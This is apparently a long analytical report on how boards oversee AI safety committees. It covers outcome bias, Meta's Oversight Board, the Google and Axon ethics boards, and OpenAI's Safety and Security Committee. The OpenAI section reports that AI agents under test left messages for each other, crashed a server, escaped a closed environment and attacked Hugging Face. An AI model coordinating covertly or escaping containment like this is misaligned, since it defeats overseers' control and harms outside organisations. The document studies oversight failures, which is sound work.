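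Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are still reasonable evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose a careful committee's releases lead to a serious accident 1 percent of the time, and a careless committee's 5 percent. A board that was 80 percent sure its committee was careful should be only 44 percent sure after one accident. That is a good reason to read the file on that release. But once the directors know everything the members knew, they can learn nothing more from the accident about how well the members decided.

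The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises staff who review cases to consider the information available at the time of the decision before giving feedback. A board could go further and have an outside expert rate the file without knowing how the release turned out.

Members also think differently when they expect someone to judge them. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large body of research and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, wants to hear how they reached their view, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

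When people know what their audience wants to hear, the easiest course is to agree. Once they have committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments to defend themselves. The board should therefore tell the committee in January that it will question members about some of the year's files, and directors should not say when they hope to launch until the committee has voted.

Most of this research took place in single laboratory sessions. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test, in which 1,850 people spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three systems:

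- Under outcome accountability, only the accuracy of the forecasts counted.
- Under process accountability, forecasters earned points for habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, and for explanations that other forecasters found useful.
- Under the hybrid system, accuracy and process each counted for half.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. Answering "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The averaged forecasts of the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew over time. But the process group's explanations led readers to change their own forecasts 10.6 percent of the time, against 8.2 percent for the outcome group's.

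These results favour judging by outcomes, but the forecasters had up to 137 questions with clear answers. A committee with eight releases a year would need 17 years to decide as many cases, and when it holds a model back, nobody finds out what releasing it would have done. Chang and colleagues also tested only one version of each system. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation, found that accountability generally didn't improve judgment on tasks where chance strongly affects the result or politics influences people's views, and sometimes made it worse.

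A board can still judge a committee by outcomes on smaller questions that resolve quickly. Before each release, every committee member could write down the probability that outside testers will get around the model's safety filter within 30 days. After a year or two, the board would have a few dozen scored forecasts. It could judge the release decisions themselves by how the committee made them, since there are too few to judge by results and the results depend heavily on luck.

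### What twenty approvals in a row can mean

Directors who see few outcomes may look at the committee's votes instead. Suppose a sound committee would object to one release in ten. If the cases are independent, the chance that it approves twenty in a row is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. Such a run would be unusual for a sound committee, but it wouldn't prove that the committee was bad. The probability falls below 5 percent only at 29 approvals in a row, which would take more than three and a half years at eight releases a year.

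The board's conclusion should also depend on what it thought beforehand. A rubber-stamp committee always approves twenty out of twenty. If the directors initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that they had such a committee, twenty approvals should raise that to 48 percent. If they thought the chance was 1 percent, it should rise only to about 8 percent.

The one-in-ten figure is a guess. A sound committee that would object to only one release in twenty has a 36 percent chance of approving twenty in a row. A board can improve its guess by asking outside experts to read ten old files and mark the releases they would have held.

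The calculation also fails if engineers fix most problems before the vote, because the minutes then record those releases as approvals. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, can ask for a delay without refusing anything. If informal requests settle three objections out of four, a committee that objects to one release in ten will formally refuse only one in forty. It has a 60 percent chance of approving twenty in a row, so the count of refusals is nearly useless.

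The board therefore needs a record of the informal delays. The secretary can keep a log of the planned release date when testing begins, each request the committee makes, what the engineers changed, and the actual release date. The committee's analysts should make these entries on the day, because members under criticism can easily misremember having raised concerns. If twenty approvals came with six delays and six repairs, the members are probably doing their job, but if there were no delays or changes, the directors should start reading the committee's files.

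### Meta and the duty to respond

An advisory committee can't refuse anything, so its influence depends on whether the governing body has to answer it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has accepted a duty to answer its Oversight Board, an outside body that it funds to review its decisions about users' posts. Here Meta is the governing body and the Oversight Board, despite its name, is the committee.

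The Board decides some matters and advises on others. In September 2026, it ruled on a fake video that showed a Scottish politician saying things about refugees that the politician had never said. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reported that Meta had left the video up but agreed to remove it after the ruling. The Board also recommended broader rules on manipulated images. Meta doesn't have to adopt those recommendations, but it must respond to them within 60 days.

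A deadline for responding makes advice harder to ignore, but the recipient can respond without acting on it. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to develop a way of measuring how well it protects elections and to share the results. On October 20, 2026, the Board said that Meta often cites totals, such as the number of accounts it has removed, but still has no public measures of whether its enforcement works (Oversight Board, 2026).

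The governing body can also limit what it has to answer by choosing what to ask the committee. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, which users write. It didn't consult its Oversight Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*. Meta later asked the Board which countries to leave out when it expanded the notes abroad. The Board answered in March 2026 but made no recommendation on whether expanding was wise, as VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports.

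*Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board advised Meta to exclude some countries from the rollout or delay it there, including those with repressive governments, armed conflict or major elections coming up. On September 9, Meta said it had begun testing in 16 Latin American countries and hoped the notes would eventually replace fact-checking there. Other users couldn't yet see the notes. The next day, the Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the careful testing but said some of the countries had the risks it had warned about. It also hadn't yet received the first report it had requested, on how Meta would decide which countries were ready.

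Just Security sees the Board's advice on Community Notes as evidence that the Board can meaningfully check the company. That seems fair for the cautious testing, but Meta had settled the larger question before asking for advice. A governing board that copies Meta's deadline should therefore also list the subjects on which it must consult the committee. It should answer each piece of advice by stating whether it accepts the advice, who will carry it out, and by when. On that date, the secretary would report whether the advice had been carried out.

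### Dissolution at Google, resignation at Axon

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. Within days, more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. They objected to her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. On April 4, before the council had met, Google dissolved it.

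Google might have settled the dispute over the council's membership by replacing a member, but that would have required a reason, and Google had published no criteria for choosing or removing anyone. Dropping James would have looked like a political purge, but many employees would have been angry if she had stayed. Dissolving the council avoided that choice, but Google also lost the six other remaining advisers, who had done nothing wrong. It was also easy, because the council had no powers that someone else would have needed to take over.

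A company can reduce this risk by publishing the selection criteria and inviting objections before it names the members. If dissolving a committee required votes at two meetings two weeks apart, the process would take longer than the nine days that Google's council existed.

At Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, members of the AI ethics board chose to leave. In 2019, Axon had followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. In spring 2022, the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive publicly announced plans to develop such drones for schools.

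Nine of the twelve members resigned in June. Only eight had voted against the earlier trial, which suggests that members objected to the company bypassing its advisers as well as to the drones. Axon paused the project at about the same time, but the project's announcement had drawn so much public criticism that it is hard to tell how much the resignations influenced the decision.

Resignation is an advisory committee's strongest sanction, but the committee can use it only once. When members resign, the company loses its most determined critics and can appoint friendlier advisers. A mass resignation usually means that the governing body missed an earlier chance to respond. Axon could have promised to tell its advisers before acting against their advice and to wait ten working days for their reply. A board should also let departing members send their reasons to every director, not only the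 chair.

Resignations from a deciding committee can have a more direct effect. If all three members of the invented company's committee quit, nobody can clear a model, so releases stop. The board then has a strong reason to fill the seats quickly with people who will approve releases, but it should apply the normal selection criteria however long that takes.

### A review after an accident

In March, the invented company's safety committee clears a model by two votes to one. In June, criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital cancels operations for eleven days. The committee suspends the model. The four directors outside the committee now have to decide whether its members judged badly, were misled, or were following a bad mandate.

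The directors hire a lawyer and a testing expert who have never worked for the company. The secretary gives them the copy of the March file that she stored on the day of the decision. They first check whether the break-in was related to that decision. It was, because the attackers had the model write code to exploit the hospital's software, which is the skill the tests measure. If the attackers had only used the model to translate an email, the break-in would have been poor evidence against the committee.

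**Did someone mislead the members?** Under Annex A of the mandate, the committee may not clear a model that writes working attack code in more than 10 percent of tests. The March file reports one success in twenty tests. But the engineers' logs show three rounds of twenty, with one, four and five successes, and a product manager sent the committee only the first. The true result was ten out of sixty, or 17 percent. So someone did mislead the committee, and its members would be happy for the review to end with that finding.

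**Did the members judge badly?** They should have been worried even by the incomplete file. A model exactly at the 10 percent limit has a 39 percent chance of producing one success or none in twenty tests. One success was therefore inconclusive, and the mandate requires a hold when the evidence is inconclusive. The dissenting member had asked for 100 tests, but the other two replied in writing that twenty was the usual number.

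To guard against outcome bias, the expert removes the model's name from the file and gives it to two colleagues along with four other files. Neither colleague knows which release led to harm. Both call the decision incorrect but not unreasonable, which is −1 on Baron and Hershey's scale. The two members did make a mistake, but a smaller one than the news from the hospital suggests.

**Was the mandate wrong?** The board shares the blame. Annex A gives a limit but no minimum number of tests, and it does not require the engineers to report every round. The committee's last ten clearances all relied on twenty tests, and no director asked about that number, although each two-page report to the board stated it.

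The directors choose a response to each finding:

- They refer the product manager to the chief executive, and add to her mandate that nobody may withhold a test result from the committee.
- They send the ten earlier clearances back and ask the committee to retest every model still on sale.
- They change Annex A so that every round counts, the engineers run at least 100 tests, and no more than four may succeed. A model at the 10 percent limit would pass that test only 2 percent of the time. Because this tightens the rules, it takes effect at once.
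- They ask the two members for a written explanation but leave them in their seats, and record that another clearance on inconclusive evidence would count as neglect.

The board doesn't need to override the committee, because the committee has already suspended the model. The board publishes a summary that leaves out the attack method but includes its own failure to ask about the number of tests.

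The board would have had good cause to remove the two members if they had seen all three rounds and cleared the model anyway. But if the engineers had run 100 tests, reported three successes and hidden nothing, the committee would have done its job. The directors would then have had to ask whether their limit was too high or whether they had knowingly accepted a risk that came true. Dismissing the members in that case would mainly have given their successors a reason to hold back every model.

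## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as a test case

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, which gives it much the same power as the committee in the invented company. Outsiders can read part of its mandate because two state attorneys general negotiated some of the terms with OpenAI in 2025. They can also compare those terms with events in 2026, when OpenAI lost control of models it was testing.

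### Who oversees whom

OpenAI consists of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group, which the Foundation controls through a special class of shares. The Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work at least as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI Group builds and sells the models. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a stated public purpose alongside profit.

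| Overseer | Whom it oversees | How it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | The Foundation's board | Regular meetings, advance notice of major changes, subpoenas, lawsuits |
| The Foundation's board | The Safety and Security Committee | Writing its mandate and choosing its members |
| The Foundation's board | The company's board | Appointing and removing directors |
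| The Safety and Security Committee | The company's leadership | Approving or stopping actions that affect safety |
| The company's leadership | The Safety Advisory Group | Setting its tasks in the company's safety framework |

The attorneys general oversee the Foundation because they supervise charities on the public's behalf, not because they delegated any power to it. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means everybody, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the other rows, the overseer is the principal and the body it oversees is its delegate.

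The committee therefore acts on behalf of the Foundation's board and oversees the company's managers. It probably relies a good deal on the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's safety framework has this group determine which dangers to plan for, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and whether the safeguards are good enough. If the group makes a mistake, the committee may receive it as a settled finding.

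The Not For Private Gain campaign opposed OpenAI's restructuring, so its judgments call for some caution. Tyler Whitmer, the first signatory of its 2026 update, also represents the plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit against OpenAI and other developers, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But the update relies heavily on court transcripts and OpenAI's own publications, which others can check.

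When the campaign wrote its update, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Directors who have approved a launch as members of the company's board are unlikely to object to it as members of the Foundation's. The committee matters so much because the rest of the Foundation's board is badly placed to check the company.

### From giving advice to stopping releases

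The nonprofit's board had trouble getting information before the committee existed. In November 2023 it dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within days. According to Public Citizen's *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, the board had not known about a release of ChatGPT or other key matters. Public Citizen, a consumer group, is another of OpenAI's critics and a plaintiff in the lawsuit in which Whitmer is a lawyer.

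OpenAI set up its first Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. It began with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, so Altman was helping to review processes he was responsible for as chief executive.

In September 2024, OpenAI turned the committee into an independent oversight body without him. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it had four members:

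- Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

The company's leaders would brief the members on safety tests before major releases, and the members would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. The committee could now delay a release, but OpenAI said the committee would do this "along with the full board", which left unclear whether it could act alone.

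The committee nearly lost its connection to the company. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects in health care, education and science, with no more say over the company than any minority shareholder. The attorneys general objected, and OpenAI changed the plan. In late October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the new version in return for a list of commitments. The longer published text of these commitments is the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which neither side can end without the other's consent. A court in San Francisco settles disputes about it.

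### A strong power in a partly secret mandate

Six clauses of the memorandum matter most for the committee.

| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | How much risk the mission allows |
| 9 | The committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety actions | Which actions count |
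| 10 | The chair may not be a company director, but can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the board's information | How the chair learns of anything the company's board hasn't heard |
| 11 | The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it | Whether it can halt training or testing as easily |
| 13 | The company gives the Foundation reasonable staff and resources free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute about them | How much the committee gets |
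| 14 | Within a year, a second Foundation director will serve only on the Foundation's board | Whether that director joins the committee |

Clause 8 ranks the goals, as a good mandate should, but sets no target comparable to the Bank of England's 2 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) recounts that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist have argued that the future is safer if many people have access to powerful AI than if few do. A director who believes this could cite the mission to support an early release, while another could cite it to oppose one. The clause stops directors from arguing that a delay would cost stockholders too much, but they can still argue that it would deprive the public of a useful product.

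Even the ban on financial arguments is harder to obey than it seems, because the Foundation is itself a large stockholder. The campaign Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If holding back a model lowered the company's value by 1 percent, the Foundation would have about $2 billion less for its charitable work. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that this reward could bias the committee towards speed. Clause 8 forbids the company's directors to count such gains, but outsiders cannot see whether they do.

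Clause 11 is an example of one-sided discretion, because nothing in the memorandum lets the committee be laxer than the company's thresholds. The committee can act without proving that a model crossed a threshold, which is useful because thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. The memorandum doesn't limit how long the committee can hold a model, a reasonable choice for members who lean only mildly towards caution.

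The approval right in clause 9 is harder to assess. It has to be "consistent with current practice", and the memorandum leaves the details to a written decision by the nonprofit's board from September 15, 2024. According to Not For Private Gain, neither that decision nor the contract with the company is public. The California attorney general is entitled to the contract, so at least one overseer can check it. But fire-alarm oversight works badly when the rules are secret. An engineer who sees managers start a dangerous test without asking the committee can't tell whether they have broken a rule, so the engineer may not report them.

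Compared with the specimen mandate, the memorandum gives the committee strong powers but lacks a minimum testing period, a review date and an escalation trigger. The unpublished documents may contain all three.

### Members with opinions, and perhaps no staff

Because the chair can't be a company director, at least one member never has to defend the company's decisions as his own. However, the California Attorney General's Office obtained much better protection for the committee's powers than for its members. The memorandum names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring, and it doesn't fix anyone's term, limit the reasons for removal or set the number of seats. The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but that duty doesn't clearly cover changes in membership. If no other document protects the members, the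 Foundation's board could leave the committee's powers in place and appoint people who won't use them.

The committee's latest known appointment suggests the opposite. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded a research nonprofit and became an adviser to the US government's centre for AI standards. He will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

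Christiano is the kind of expert that Gailmard and Patty's model predicts, someone who learned the subject because he cares about the outcome. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He described these figures as subjective beliefs. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A board that wanted automatic approval would probably not have chosen him. But the other members can outvote him, so his expertise will help most if it changes how they vote.

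Christiano's appointment probably also satisfies the rule about a second nonprofit-only director, because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two such directors within a year, including the chair, and Kolter and Christiano make two. The California clause is less clear because it refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean somebody who was already on the board in October 2025. The Foundation's announcement of the appointment mentioned its commitments to both attorneys general but didn't claim to have fulfilled this one.

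Other appointments have drawn criticism. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in the summer of 2026, and Not For Private Gain points out that each runs a significant OpenAI customer. Another group of critics, EyesOnOpenAI, complained to California's attorney general about shares in Cerebras, a chip company that does business with OpenAI. ArcaMax reports that the group said D'Angelo, Altman and two others held such shares, and called their ties "evidence of self-dealing". This is only an allegation, but a committee member who owned part of a supplier would have a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly.

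The lack of known staff may be a bigger problem than any single conflict. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anybody works for the committee full-time, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His testimony suggests that he doesn't think of the Foundation mainly as an overseer, but he was answering a question about safety research, so it doesn't prove that the Foundation neglects oversight.

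OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If reading the file on each case took two hours, four committee members splitting the files would each need about 40 hours, before asking any questions or looking at a release. Two full-time analysts could read the same files in two weeks and pick out the ten worst cases. Clause 13 seems to entitle the Foundation to demand such analysts from the company, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. But analysts on loan from the company would be less independent than ones the committee hired itself.

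### Two formal delays and one release

The best evidence of how the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk challenged OpenAI's conversion into a business. Kolter told the court in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times, its members had asked for more information or data before their final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody at the company had resisted.

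Kolter's testimony shows that the committee doesn't approve everything without comment, even though most of the delays he described would never appear in a count of formal refusals. But his testimony doesn't include how many releases the committee reviewed, which models it delayed, or how long the delays lasted. A count of delays would treat a two-day delay to finish a report the same as a two-month delay to fix a dangerous fault.

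Managers' lack of resistance could mean that they accept the committee's authority, or that its members ask only for what they expect managers to accept. One way to tell is to look at the most expensive delay. If managers gave up a planned launch date without complaint because the committee wanted another month of tests, the first explanation is more likely.

Outsiders can learn even less from OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company had concluded that the model's hacking abilities were at the critical level, the highest in its safety framework. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not yet updated the framework to specify safeguards for such models, so the committee had no published standard to apply. Because the committee can halt any release, it must have let this one go ahead, but that doesn't show whether the members were unanimous or what conditions they set.

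OpenAI had also paused some of Astra's training and testing in August. If the committee asked for the pause, its members were doing much more than clearing releases. If managers decided on it alone, the pause is evidence of their caution but not of the committee's.

### What the committee knew before July 21

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a closed testing environment at OpenAI. To judge the committee's part in this, one has to know what its members heard and when. Not For Private Gain used OpenAI's accounts and press reports to reconstruct the preceding weeks, which included several moments when somebody could have told them:

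- **May 12.** Agents that should have been working separately began leaving messages for each other. A team noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance.
- **June 27.** Staff linked suspicious activity to one of OpenAI's own evaluations, but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **July 4.** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests three days later.
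- **July 21.** OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. It had found out only after Hugging Face raised the alarm.

OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee's members about the earlier warnings. Kolter's testimony doesn't show whether they were told, because he gave it on or around May 12, when the messages had just begun.

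The remedy depends on what happened to the June warning. If managers understood it and kept it from the committee, the Foundation's board should treat that as a serious breach by the company. If nobody understood it, even perfect access to every manager would not have alerted the committee's members. If the members did hear in June and let the tests continue, the board has to question its own committee. The known facts fit the second explanation best, since the staff closest to the problem seem to have underestimated it, but they don't rule out the others.

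An escalation trigger is most useful when nobody recognises a warning, because it doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is important. If the company had been required to tell the committee within 24 hours whenever a model under test went beyond its set limits, a report on June 28 would have given the members almost two weeks to ask for a halt. They could well have dismissed it, as the staff did. But a second group, including at least one expert in the field, would have looked at the evidence.

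The committee probably had the power to stop the tests. Clause 11 names only releases, but clause 9 gives the committee oversight of models' development as well as their deployment. Its known routines are narrower than its powers. In OpenAI's 2024 description, managers brief the members about major releases, and the agents got out long before anyone asked the committee to approve one. The chair's right to the company board's information wouldn't have helped either, unless somebody had already told that board.

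Warnings can get lost at every step on their way to the committee. If an engineer, a manager and an executive each passed on a warning 70 percent of the time, the committee would hear about only 34 percent of warnings. If it also had its own analysts who independently noticed half of all warnings, it would hear about 67 percent. Outside assessors such as Transluce can add a similar second route for warnings, but their assessments began only in the autumn.

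### A letter from three dismissed researchers

Employees can also warn a committee directly, though they may be afraid to. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

A week later they published a letter to the committee and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may deal with outside safety groups. They also wrote that they had acted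 within the company's norms. Wang, for example, said she had opened a sensitive email by accident because the IT department had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she had reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company spoke of a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. Korbak disputes this, saying OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR.

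Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a real rule and colleagues can still conclude that talking to outsiders is dangerous. That fear matters to the committee whether or not the employee broke a rule, because frightened staff report fewer problems.

The committee could look into the matter without taking over a personnel decision. It could ask an outside lawyer to read the file and report whether the company applied its rules to these three the same way it had to others. A member could also talk privately to everyone who worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In future, the Foundation's board could require the company's managers to give the committee their reasons before dismissing anyone working on an investigation the committee oversees. The managers would still make the decision.

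### California goes to court

If the Foundation's board fails to correct its committee, the attorneys general are next in line to do so. Under clause 18 of the memorandum, senior people from OpenAI meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a different Foundation committee, on mission and strategy, are available twice a year. The clause doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee, so California's attorney general, who did most to protect that committee's powers, has no guaranteed meeting with its members.

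After the attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went beyond routine contact with OpenAI. He opened a formal investigation and served the company with a subpoena around the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and broke its own internal policies. He says it answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is right, he had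 to rely on whatever the company chose to tell him, as the committee may have had to.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Not For Private Gain accepts that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's case the most serious. No court had ruled on the allegations when Bonta filed them, and OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control doesn't mean 80 confirmed attacks, as the International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as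 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out.

The state is suing both the company and the Foundation that oversees it. Its two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of the 2025 memorandum, and the opening paragraphs of the complaint don't mention the committee. The state can therefore win without proving that the committee failed, and a loss wouldn't show that the committee did its job.

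The fines could be small. The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay at most $200,000. The total would be far larger if the court counted every user OpenAI had misled. Any fine on the Foundation would come out of money meant for charity. A court order to change how OpenAI tests and monitors its models would probably do more for safety than a fine.

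The lawsuit may also resolve the question about the committee. Both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before a trial, so the state could ask for the committee's minutes from May to July. The public could have learned this faster, and without a legal fight, from a single dated line in a report.

### What a yearly report could add

Clause 17 requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The restructuring took effect in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. Not For Private Gain, which had seen no report by September 2026, asked OpenAI to cover the committee's powers, resources and actions in it.

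On the public evidence, OpenAI's arrangement is strongest in the committee's mandate, has improved in its choice of members, and is weakest in the information the committee receives. Each of these areas has gaps that OpenAI could fill by writing a page or two.

| Task | Documented | Unknown or disputed | What OpenAI could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The committee can halt releases | Which other decisions need its approval | The 2024 board decision and the contract |
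| Members | Two Foundation directors don't serve on the company's board | Whether the committee has staff, and whether members' outside interests affect them | Staff numbers, budget and a register of interests |
| Information | Managers brief the committee on releases | Whether anyone told it about the warnings before the attack | The date on which it heard of each serious incident |
| Correction | The committee has delayed releases | Whether it has ever ordered changes to training or testing | Each order, the reason for it and what the company did |

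OpenAI would have to leave out some technical reasons, but dates, staff numbers and a list of orders would reveal little about its models and nothing about what committee members said to each other.

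## How other AI developers arrange safety oversight, and what the rules require

OpenAI's committee can halt a release under terms that two attorneys general negotiated. Most other developers have no comparable agreement, so outsiders depend on what each company chooses to publish, mainly its safety framework.

### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every framework on each criterion and published the passage and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can see what to dispute.

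Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. The gap between best practice and the median was widest for governance, where best practice scored 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

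On board oversight, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90 percent, Anthropic scored 25 percent, and the other nine companies scored 10 percent or less. The order was different for having a senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent, three companies scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

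These scores are for documents, and a document can leave out a real power. For example, a trust elects several of Anthropic's directors, but that power comes from the company's charter and share structure. A document can also describe oversight that doesn't happen in practice. OpenAI's 90 percent doesn't show whether its committee heard about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality. They also took their benchmark from an earlier proposal led by SaferAI's own Siméon Campos. A low score means that a framework lacks elements of that proposal, which is weaker evidence about how safe the company is.

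The study's findings about wording are more useful to a board than the scores. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one briefly and then continuing development.

### Anthropic's trust

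Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public purpose. Anthropic thought this wasn't enough because, as *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the legal form permits directors to put the public first but doesn't make them answer to anybody on the public's behalf. The company therefore created a trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and gave them a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the directors.

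The trust gained its board seats slowly. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a plan to increase the number over time, and The Information reported at one stage that the trust controlled one of five seats. In May 2025 the trustees appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, the trust could elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

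The trust is weaker than that count makes it look. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trustees choose three directors on their own and nominate a fourth, whom they can appoint or remove only with the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee. If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the three whom shareholders elected didn't, the fourth director would decide, and the trustees couldn't replace that person over the founders' objection.

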